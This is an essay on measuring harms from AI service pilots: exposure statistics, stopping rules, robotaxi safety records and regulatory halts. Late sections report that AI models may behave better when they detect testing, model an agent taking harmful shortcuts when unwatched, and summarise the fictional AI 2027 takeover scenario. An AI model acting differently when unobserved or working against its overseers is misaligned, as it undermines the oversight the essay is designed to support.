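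Fraud, cyberattacks and political persuasion can reach people anywhere, so an increase in them that starts with users in the pilot region may show up equally in regions without the service. National employers cause a similar problem. A bank that sees the agent working well may stop hiring clerks in all its branches, and evaluators would then find no difference in its hiring between regions with and without the service. Pay that unions negotiate nationally and prices at national retail chains also change in all regions or not at all.

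Residents of the comparison regions already ask general chatbots about benefits and symptoms. The pilot can therefore measure what the government's agent adds to existing AI use, but not how AI as a whole affects clinics or jobs.

To measure effects like these, evaluators have to compare something other than places. They can check whether pay has fallen more in occupations whose work AI can largely do than in other occupations, although other changes in the economy may affect the two groups differently. If the work passes through a single website, its owner can run an experiment there. Crépon and colleagues cite an experiment by the economist Amanda Pallais, who gave some workers in an online marketplace a short job and found little evidence that others lost work as a result. For persuasion and cyberattacks, the best available comparison may be between national figures from before and after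 the launch, though many other things will have changed in between.

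## Setting the size and length of the pilot to catch rare harms

Even with the right comparison regions, a pilot may end before its worst harm has happened to anyone. How rare a harm it can catch depends on its exposure, which is the number of people using the service multiplied by how long they use it. If all 1 million people in the region use the service for a year, the exposure is 1 million person-years.

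### The rule of three

Suppose each person has a small chance r of suffering some harm in a year. One person escapes it with probability 1 − r, and all n people escape it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The chance that the pilot produces at least one case is therefore

1 − e^(−rn) = 1 − e^(−rate × exposure).

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a case, evaluators need e^(−rn) to equal 0.05, which happens when rn is about 3. This gives the rule of three: if nothing happens in n units of exposure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A year without a case in the region is good evidence that the rate is below 3 per million, but not that it is much lower.

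| True rate per person per year | Expected cases in the pilot | Chance of at least one | Cases a year nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 500 |
| 3 in 1 million | 3 | 95% | 150 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 50 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | About 10% | 5 |

If a case does occur, the upper limit rises. With one case it is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

The formula assumes that cases are independent, which is often untrue of software. A faulty update that gives 2,000 patients the wrong dose in one morning is a single event. If bad updates are the main danger, evaluators should count updates instead of people, which leaves them with a much smaller sample. Twelve monthly updates without a fault are still compatible with a fault rate of one in five.

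For harms that appear quickly, size and length are interchangeable, because 2 million people for one year give the same exposure as 1 million for two. A one-year pilot will not detect slow harms, such as missed cancers, however large the region, unless evaluators keep following the patients after it ends.

### From one case to a halt

Somebody also has to recognise that the service caused the harm. Suppose 100 residents a year already die of sudden heart-rhythm problems. That number typically varies by about 10 from year to year by chance, so nobody would notice three extra deaths from badly judged prescription renewals. The agent would have to cause more than 25 extra deaths in the region in a year for evaluators to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant rise. If it were used nationwide, the same death rate would mean more than 1,250 extra deaths a year.

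Evaluators can do much better by investigating individual cases. A doctor who reviews the agent's logs after each such death may find that it renewed a drug it should have stopped. Some harms would not ordinarily occur, so evaluators can identify them from a single case without statistics. An example is the agent paying a thousand people's benefits into one bank account.

This suggests a way to estimate the detection probability, d, which earlier sections assumed. If people recognise a share q of cases, the chance of at least one recognised case is 1 − e^(−qrn). If a harm affects 3 people per million a year and staff recognise half the cases, they have a 78 percent chance of recognising at least one, down from the 95 percent chance that one occurs. Officials will seldom stop a popular service over one case, though. If they wait for a second, the chance falls to 44 percent, and if they then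 halt the service four times out of five, d is only about 0.35.

Doubling the exposure would raise d to 0.64. Recognising every case instead of half would have the same effect, probably for less money and without harming an average of three more people. But if officials act only four times out of five, more exposure or monitoring cannot raise d above 0.8.

### How many miles a robotaxi has to drive

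Robotaxis are the best-measured case, because the cars record their mileage and police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would show, with the same confidence, that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

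These distances are minimums, because they assume a perfect record. If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent lower than the human one, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. Demonstrating a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and that pilots might be an "essential intermediate step".

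Ten years later, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) gave the total through March as just over 220 million. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the company would still need more than fifty years to reach 11 billion.

Waymo has already driven enough miles to measure harms more common than death. It reports about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. It also reports about 180 crashes causing any injury, 82 percent fewer than the just over 1,000 expected of human drivers.

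### Two human benchmarks

Such percentages depend on the human drivers chosen for comparison. Waymo starts with crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates, excluding those on freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher on dense city streets. It also raises the human injury figure, because drivers fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, used the same approach.

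Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports to the federal regulator for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by car insurers. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a famous name. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes met this test, even counting the doubtful ones. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of the crashes that met it in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers.

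| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Main outcomes | Serious-injury, injury and airbag crashes | Crashes a person would report to police |
| Unreported human crashes | Raises the human injury figure | Leaves out minor robotaxi crashes |
| Human drivers compared | Same counties, weighted towards Waymo's routes | Whole urban area |
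| Reduction | 95% (serious injury), 82% (any injury) | 68% |

The choice of area matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark is only about one and a half times theirs, a gap that the allowance for unreported crashes can explain by itself. The gap in San Francisco is much larger, probably mostly because of the weighting and because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, where Waymo was not operating. Waymo's benchmark is closer to the right comparison, but it relies more on modelling. The choice of benchmark doesn't change the conclusion, since Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, is about half of even the lower human figure.

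Both comparisons measure the cars against average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving, and both count crashes that the robotaxi did nothing to cause. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 more recent crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure but doesn't explain why airbags also went off far less often.

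People disagree somewhat about how far outsiders can check all this. When an expert complained of having no raw data, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download the crash reports. That is true, but Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the written accounts. Waymo is also the only company that publishes enough mileage for anyone to calculate a rate. A pilot's sponsor should make publishing exposure data a condition of the permit, because a count of harms is almost useless without it.

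There is no equivalent of the police records for the benefits agent. The invented country probably doesn't know how often its clerks wrongly refuse a claim, or how often its doctors renew a drug they should have stopped. Evaluators should measure both for some months before the launch so that they have something to compare the agent's error rate with.

### Why Austin looked worse

*Rise of the machines* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but about 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, neither of which counted as an injury crash. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate in Austin would have been 48 percent lower than the human rate.

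With two crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 87 percent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the sample was relatively small. Chance alone could therefore explain the result. Real causes may also have contributed, since Waymo had only begun limited operation in Austin in 2024 and its early routes may have been harder than the average road in the urban area.

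Later data suggest chance, or at least a problem that did not last. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark and no serious-injury crashes. By the rule of three, its true rate of serious-injury crashes there could be as high as 0.14 per million miles, just under the human benchmark of 0.17. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta either, but it has driven only 8.6 million miles there, so its rate could be as high as 0.35, above Atlanta's benchmark of 0.22.

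A government that had run its only robotaxi pilot in Austin in 2024 would have learned almost nothing about safety, even though the cars drove in real traffic. Even a large pilot can reveal little about a particular type of crash. In the IIHS data, Waymo cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent higher than that of human drivers, but the confidence interval ran from 62 percent lower to more than three times as high. Evaluators of the benefits agent would have the same problem when studying a small group, such as people on dialysis.

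### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their test requires that nobody die. According to Westword, Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal collisions by August 2026. In two, human drivers struck empty Waymos from behind. In the third, in Dallas, a driver hit a pedestrian, and FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that the collision pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. No one judged the Waymo to be at fault in any of them.

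If the two rear-end collisions count, the distance needed to match the human death rate rises to about 580 million miles. Excluding them because the Waymo wasn't at fault would make the comparison unfair, since the human benchmark includes blameless drivers.

A better benchmark is how often human drivers are involved in fatal crashes on similar roads. The figures in *Rise of the machines* imply a rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about six over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo had two, not counting the later death in Dallas. If its cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6 percent. This is encouraging but just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report on deaths separately.

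The indirect evidence is stronger. Cars that have about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have 58 probably also kill fewer people, unless they have some rare fault that kills without first causing lesser injuries. The record cannot rule out such a fault, especially in conditions the cars have rarely driven in. As Quartz (2026) reported, analysts note that the data cover only urban roads Waymo had already mapped, and the company says none of its cities has much snow.

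### Why exposure counts for less with general-purpose AI

The formula assumes that the rate of harm stays constant during and after the pilot. This is roughly true for a car on a fixed set of streets, but there are at least three reasons to doubt it for a general-purpose model.

A pilot may outlast the model it is testing because developers replace their models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Suppose a benefits pilot had started with the first model and switched to the second on its release. The first would have had five months of use, or about 417,000 person-years. If it caused no harm in that time, its true rate of harm could still be 7.2 per million people a year. Those months would be even weaker evidence about the second model, which is the one the country would get.

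Waymo also changes its software, and most of its safety figures pool all the versions. It argues that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that safety researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' emergency braking systems. Pooling is reasonable when each version does the same job a little better. It is riskier for a language model, because a new version may have new abilities, and so may fail in ways the old one could not.

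A sponsor could freeze the model during the pilot, but the developer may stop supporting it, and by the end the government must choose between launching an old model and an untested one. It may be better to let the model change, record exposure separately for each version, and run the old and new versions side by side for some weeks on similar residents. If a new model arrives every five months, a larger region will also catch more immediate harms than a longer pilot, because exposure to any one version can grow only by adding people.

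People adapt to the system too. In the first months, residents and clerks tend to check what a new agent tells them. After a year without trouble, they probably check less and miss errors that a clerk would once have caught. Fraudsters adapt by trying things until something works and then telling others. An eight-month pilot with no fraud may have ended before anyone found a method that works.

The size of the pilot also changes what attackers are willing to try. Suppose an attack costs $5 million to develop and would steal $1 per user. In a region of 1 million users it would lose money, so nobody would attempt it. After a national launch to 50 million users, it would bring in $50 million. A longer pilot would not reveal this attack, because the reward for developing it would still be too small.

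A system may also behave differently when it can tell that somebody is watching. In 2025 and 2026, researchers inside and outside the AI companies reported that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Some models' written reasoning referred to being tested, and in some experiments models misbehaved less when they took the situation for a test. These findings come mostly from artificial tests, so it is unclear how much this matters in everyday work such as processing claims.

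Suppose an agent would take some harmful shortcut only when it judged that nobody was watching, and that it made this judgement in 1 percent of its work during the pilot. One million person-years of use would then provide only 10,000 person-years of exposure to that harm. If the pilot recorded no cases, the rate in unwatched use could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, which could mean as many as 15,000 cases a year if the government stopped watching after a national launch.

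A bounded pilot has an advantage over a laboratory here, because its users and their problems are real. The sponsor can preserve this advantage by not mentioning the pilot in the agent's instructions and by keeping the same logging and checks after the national launch. Keeping the logging and checks is expensive, so officials will be tempted to drop them. Even with both measures, a capable system might work out from the postcodes that it serves only one region.

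### Near misses

Minor failures are much more common than disasters, so evaluators can learn from them sooner. Near misses for the benefits agent would include a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught, a payment that a clerk stopped, and an attempt to open records the agent had no permission to read. If there are 100 near misses for every injury, a pilot that would produce only 0.1 injuries on average would still produce an average of 10 near misses.

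Investigators can also learn a lot from one mild accident, before a fatal one happens, if they examine it properly. On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an inquiry, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) includes a map of the paths the car and the child took. Investigators can use such details to ask whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school at 8:30 in the morning.

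Forecasting disasters from a count of near misses is harder, because the ratio between them may differ from one system to another. Waymo's benchmarks imply that human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes, while Waymo's own cars had about one for every 60. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted ten serious crashes, when there were three. That forecast would have overestimated the danger, but the same method could underestimate it for an AI agent that rarely makes small mistakes and occasionally makes an enormous one.

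Near-miss reports also depend on people's willingness to make them. A pharmacist whose reports lead only to more paperwork will soon start correcting mistakes without reporting them. When a clinic's reports double, the agent may be making more mistakes, or staff may be reporting a larger share of them, so evaluators should check a random sample of cases themselves.

### Stress tests and simulation

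Evaluators can stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to arise. Suppose that one resident in 100,000 each year asks to renew a drug that would be dangerous in combination with another, and that the agent wrongly agrees one time in ten. The agent would then harm one resident per million each year, and the pilot would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one case. If testers instead pose as 30 patients with such combinations, they have a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, without anyone taking the drugs.

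The rule of three also applies to these tests. If the system passes all 30 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, and it would take about 3,000 passes without a failure to lower that limit to 1 in 1,000. To estimate from a failure rate how many people would be harmed, testers also have to know how often the situation arises in real life. Above all, they can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. The system may also recognise that a patient is invented, so testers should make their requests as untidy as real ones and send them through the ordinary service. They need a way to cancel any prescription or payment that results.

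With simulation, evaluators can run far more cases than they could stage with actors. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, because the cars have not yet driven enough miles to measure the death rate directly. But Waymo built the simulation itself and included only crashes that human drivers had caused, so the results cannot reveal new kinds of crashes that only a robotaxi would cause.

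Evaluators can test the benefits agent in an equivalent way by replaying several years of old claims and comparing its decisions with the final outcomes, including appeals. They could put a million claims through a new model in a few days and learn whether it makes mistakes that the previous one didn't, which partly solves the problem of model replacement. But the old files show how people dealt with clerks, so they contain no attempts to trick an AI agent, and they leave out everyone who gave up before making a claim. Evaluators can use a second AI model to play claimants and fraudsters, but then they need evidence that the simulated people behave like real ones. They can get some of that evidence from the pilot by using the simulation to predict the pilot's results beforehand and then checking how far off the predictions were.

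## Monitoring the pilot and stopping it

Evaluators who find a fault still have to get the system stopped, and by the time harm appears, the people who could stop it often have reasons to wait. The sponsor should therefore write the terms for stopping before launch, when nobody yet knows whom a halt would embarrass.

### What to settle before launch

The terms have to cover which incidents count, who reports them and how fast, who can order a halt, and how residents get served in the meantime. For the benefits agent, they might look like this:

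| Incident | Who reports it, and how fast | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into records or computers it has no permission to use | The operator, within an hour | The whole service stops after one case |
| A death or emergency admission that may be due to the agent's advice | The hospital, within a day | A duty doctor can stop medical requests |
| One cause wrongly cuts off payments to 100 people or more | The benefits office or the operator, within a day | Benefit decisions stop |
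| A single serious error, such as a refusal that costs a family its home | Clerks, doctors or residents, within a week | It counts towards a monthly limit |

Without definitions like these, the operator can usually find a reason not to count a particular case. People outside the company should also be able to report incidents directly to the government.

Several people should each be able to stop the service alone, at any hour, but restarting it should require the agreement of an independent panel, because a mistaken restart may do much more harm than the few days of queues a mistaken halt causes. California divides the power between two agencies. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted stricter rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Covington's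 *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm summary, notes that robotaxi companies must still meet the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements.

A halt can be partial, which helps because a regulator whose only option is a complete shutdown will hesitate to use it over a modest fault. Under California's new rules, the DMV can take "incremental enforcement actions" up to revoking a permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Emergency officials can also order a company's whole fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports.

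Switching off an agent can itself do harm. If an engineer stops the benefits agent halfway through a payment run, thousands of people may go unpaid. The government could decide in advance that during a halt everyone keeps receiving last month's amount, and that pharmacists may dispense a week's supply of any regular medicine. It should rehearse a halt before the launch to test whether these measures work.

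### A stopping rule

Suppose the region's clerks and doctors caused about 2 serious incidents a month before the launch, and the government will accept the same from the agent. Even if the agent is exactly that safe, some months will have 4 or 5 incidents by chance. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ a month, the chance of k or more in one month is

1 − Σ e^(−λ)λⁱ/i!, summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

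With λ = 2, a rule that halts the service at k = 7 incidents in a month gives a false alarm in about 0.5 percent of months, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 5 percent. If the agent is three times as dangerous (λ = 6), the chance of reaching 7 incidents in a given month is 39 percent. The rule then takes an average of 1/0.39, or about two and a half, months to trigger, and the service will still be running after six months one time in twenty.

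A lower limit stops a bad service sooner and a good one more often:

| Halt at | False alarm in a month | False alarm in a year | Average time to halt if λ = 6 | Average incidents by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 48% | 1.4 months | 8 |
| 6 | 1.7% | 18% | 1.8 months | 11 |
| 7 | 0.5% | 5% | 2.5 months | 15 |

Lowering the limit from 7 to 5 prevents about seven serious incidents if the agent is dangerous, but gives the government nearly an even chance of halting an acceptable service in its first year. If clerks can take over in an afternoon, 5 is probably the better limit. A sponsor could also start an investigation at 5 and halt the service at 7.

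Monthly limits are slow to catch smaller increases. If the true rate has doubled to 4 a month, a limit of 7 takes nine months to trigger on average. Evaluators can catch such increases sooner with a running total called a CUSUM (cumulative sum), which factories have long used to monitor quality. Each month they add the number of incidents and subtract 3, resetting the total to zero if it falls below that. They halt the service when the total reaches 6. Three months in a row with 5 incidents each would trigger a halt, although none reaches the monthly limit of 7. This rule has about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm in a year. It catches a doubled rate in about six months, and a tripled one about as fast as the limit of 7 does.

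Every such rule depends on honest reporting. If half the incidents go unreported after the launch, evaluators will count 3 a month when there are 6, and the limit of 7 will take about thirty months to trigger.

### Uber in Tempe

Arizona had no stopping rule when Uber tested its self-driving cars there. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber's operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, for example from vehicle to bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

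Uber suspended its road tests in every city almost at once. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. But there had been warnings before the crash. Investigators counted 37 crashes involving Uber's test cars in automated mode over the previous eighteen months, most of them caused by other drivers. Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck group, had written to executives that the cars were getting damaged nearly every other day.

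Arizona could not have acted on any of this, because it did not require companies to report crashes. In effect, the state would stop a pilot only after someone had died. The investigators named its weak oversight as one factor in the crash. Uber never resumed testing in Arizona. When it returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in each car.

### Cruise in San Francisco

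California did require reports, and a crash in 2023 showed how much their reliability depends on who writes them. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

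Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the employees had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. It obtained the full recording on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. On either account, the officials left the meeting without knowing the most important fact about the crash, and Cruise's cars kept driving for three more weeks. The company stopped its driverless cars in other states two days after the suspension and recalled 950 cars to change how they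 respond to a collision. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. A California Assembly paper from June 2026 lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

Most of Cruise's difficulty with the DMV came from a few minutes in one meeting, so a pilot's regulator should be able to copy the original data directly, without waiting for the operator to choose what to show. The crash is also a reason to rehearse halts, since the car did its worst damage during a manoeuvre that its designers had meant to be safe.

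### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In November 2026 the DMV stopped one part of a service and left the rest running. The problem had begun in Phoenix. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, Waymo's software missed ramp-closure signs and the car drove into a freeway construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes.

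On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. Because Waymo owns all its cars, it could carry out the recall by updating their software, and the update reached all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected its cars back on Bay Area freeways within days of 30 July.

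The fix did not prevent further incidents. Citing the new recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the DMV's account of the incidents that led to its order. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

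The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard" to the public because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. It told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the latest incidents happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. The order took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November.

The order had legal force only within the state, but Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, Waymo's cars had used freeways only in these three areas, the Bay Area and Los Angeles County.

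On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that one concerns closed freeway lanes and the other intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The intersection recall followed a collision, and Waymo had completed that fix on 6 November. Waymo still had no fix for the closed lanes on 30 November, so the cars were staying off freeways.

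Driverless service on ordinary streets continues. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the driverless system can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable.

This was a much more successful test of stopping than Tempe. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in October and November, and the DMV acted without waiting for one, despite Waymo's good overall safety record. A rule based only on injuries would not have triggered any action, so a sponsor should set separate limits for dangerous events in which nobody gets hurt.

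The halt could still have come sooner. If the same kind of incident recurs after a company has fixed a fault and resumed service, that is strong evidence that the fix failed, and one or two such incidents should be enough to stop that function. Such a rule might have taken the cars off freeways up to six weeks earlier. The DMV's statement to reporters mentions incidents on 18 May and on 5 and 6 November but none from October, so it is unclear how much the department knew by then.

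Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. An operator's word that it has solved a problem is therefore a weak basis for a restart, and outsiders should first test the repaired system in the situations where it failed.

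### One fault in every city

Waymo estimated in its first freeway recall that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect. They all ran the same software, so the cars in Los Angeles had the fault even if none had yet encountered cones arranged in a way that triggered it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another shared fault: on faster roads, cars might slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop. Cars in a dry city would rarely expose that fault, so a good record there would be little evidence of safety in wetter places.

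Operating in five cities therefore did not give Waymo five independent tests of its software. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system has a dangerous fault, and that a year in one city would reveal it half the time. After a clean year in one city, the chance of a fault is

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%.

If five cities each had an independent chance of revealing the fault, five clean records would reduce the figure to about 0.3 percent. But if the cities are so alike that the fault would appear in all of them or none, the figure stays at 5.3 percent however many cities the operator adds. Real cities fall somewhere between these cases, and adding cities provides more evidence when their weather, roads and habits differ.

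Running the benefits agent in two regions tests it with two sets of local offices and clinics, but because both regions use the same model, the pilot is closer to a single test of that model. If a fault in the model appears in one region, the sponsor should stop the affected function in both, unless it has good evidence that the cause is local. Neither region can then use the other's agent as a backup. The sponsor could reduce this risk by keeping an older version of the service ready or hiring a second supplier, though both suppliers may have built their agents on the same model.

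Shared software also makes repairs fast, but a bad update would spread just as quickly. Waymo updated 3,871 cars in two weeks, which no carmaker that relied on garages could have done.

### Monitoring by outsiders

In all three cases, much of the evidence came from the company that wanted to keep operating. Washington DC is trying to collect its own. Andrews (2026), in *Washington DC deploys AI to monitor AVs*, reports that the city has chosen AIWaysion, working with the engineering firm Parsons, to install roadside sensors at two busy intersections from January 2027. The system will use cameras and image-recognition software to identify driverless vehicles, track their paths, and compare their behaviour with that of human drivers.

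A recording like this would have helped the DMV in October 2023, because officials could have watched the Cruise car drag the pedestrian without asking Cruise for the video. It would also provide a human benchmark from the same place and hours, which avoids some of the arguments about which drivers to compare. But two intersections cover very little of a city, and neither is on a freeway. Roadside sensors also can't show why a car did what it did, so investigators would still need the company's data. And the city will have to check the monitoring software for mistakes, for example by having people review a sample of the footage.

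The public can't see a benefits agent at work. The closest substitute is for the service to send each log entry to an auditor's computer and the operator at the same time, so that the operator can't choose later which entries to hand over. The auditor can compare the logs with records that the operator doesn't control, such as hospital admissions, successful appeals and rent arrears. If arrears rise among people whose claims the agent handled and the operator has reported no errors, someone should review those cases. The government should commit the auditor's budget for the whole pilot, so that neither the operator nor a minister can cut it off.

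### Why stopping gets harder

A government can stop a new service fairly easily while the old one still exists. Suppose each of the region's million residents has one case a year and a clerk settles 2,000 a year, so the benefits office needs 500 clerks without the agent. In the first month all 500 still work there, so halting the agent would cause little disruption. After a year, the office may have kept only 100. If the government halts the agent then, those clerks can settle about 17,000 of the 83,000 cases that arrive each month, and after three months 200,000 people are waiting.

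A minister who hesitates at that point may be right. If the agent is causing 6 serious incidents a month and the old system caused 2, a halt would prevent 4 incidents a month but create a very long queue, and some people in the queue would also come to serious harm. So the stopping rule that made sense at launch may no longer make sense a year later, even though the agent is just as dangerous. The government can prevent much of this by paying to keep staff who can handle cases without the agent. Another 200 clerks at $50,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or $10 per resident, and would let the office settle 60 percent of cases during a halt, which should cover the urgent ones.

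Investment and jobs add to the pressure to keep the pilot running. Firms may have moved to the region because of the agent, and their employees vote. A supplier that has spent heavily expects to recover its money from the national contract, and will dispute every incident that might threaten that contract. The DMV halted Cruise even though General Motors had put billions of dollars into the company. But the DMV had not paid for Cruise or promised voters that it would succeed, whereas a minister who has done both with the benefits agent has to admit a mistake to stop it.

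These pressures reduce the detection probability, d, even if monitoring stays excellent. If officials would act on a revealed harm four times out of five in the first month but only two times out of five after a year, d falls by half, and so does the share of harm that staging avoids. One remedy is to make permission expire on a fixed date, as Utah's waivers do, so that supporters must argue for continuing, but this helps little if the clerks have already left.

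### The zones in *AI 2027*

The most extreme version of this problem appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario in which the AI systems of an American company, OpenBrain, take over more and more of its research. Tests suggest that one of these systems is secretly working against the company. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

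In "race", one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain carries on and more capable systems follow. The United States and China create special economic zones in which AI can build robots and factories without the usual permits, and the zones prosper and spread. As weeks pass without a disaster, people trust the systems more, and those who had warned of one lose credibility. The systems are waiting until they have enough robots to manage without people, and then they kill nearly everyone.

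Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario as a forecast and say it isn't a recommendation. They wanted to give concrete detail that others could dispute, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also warn that their forecast is much less certain after 2026. The scenario cannot show that real zones would go this way, but it describes a case in which a pilot's good record is worthless.

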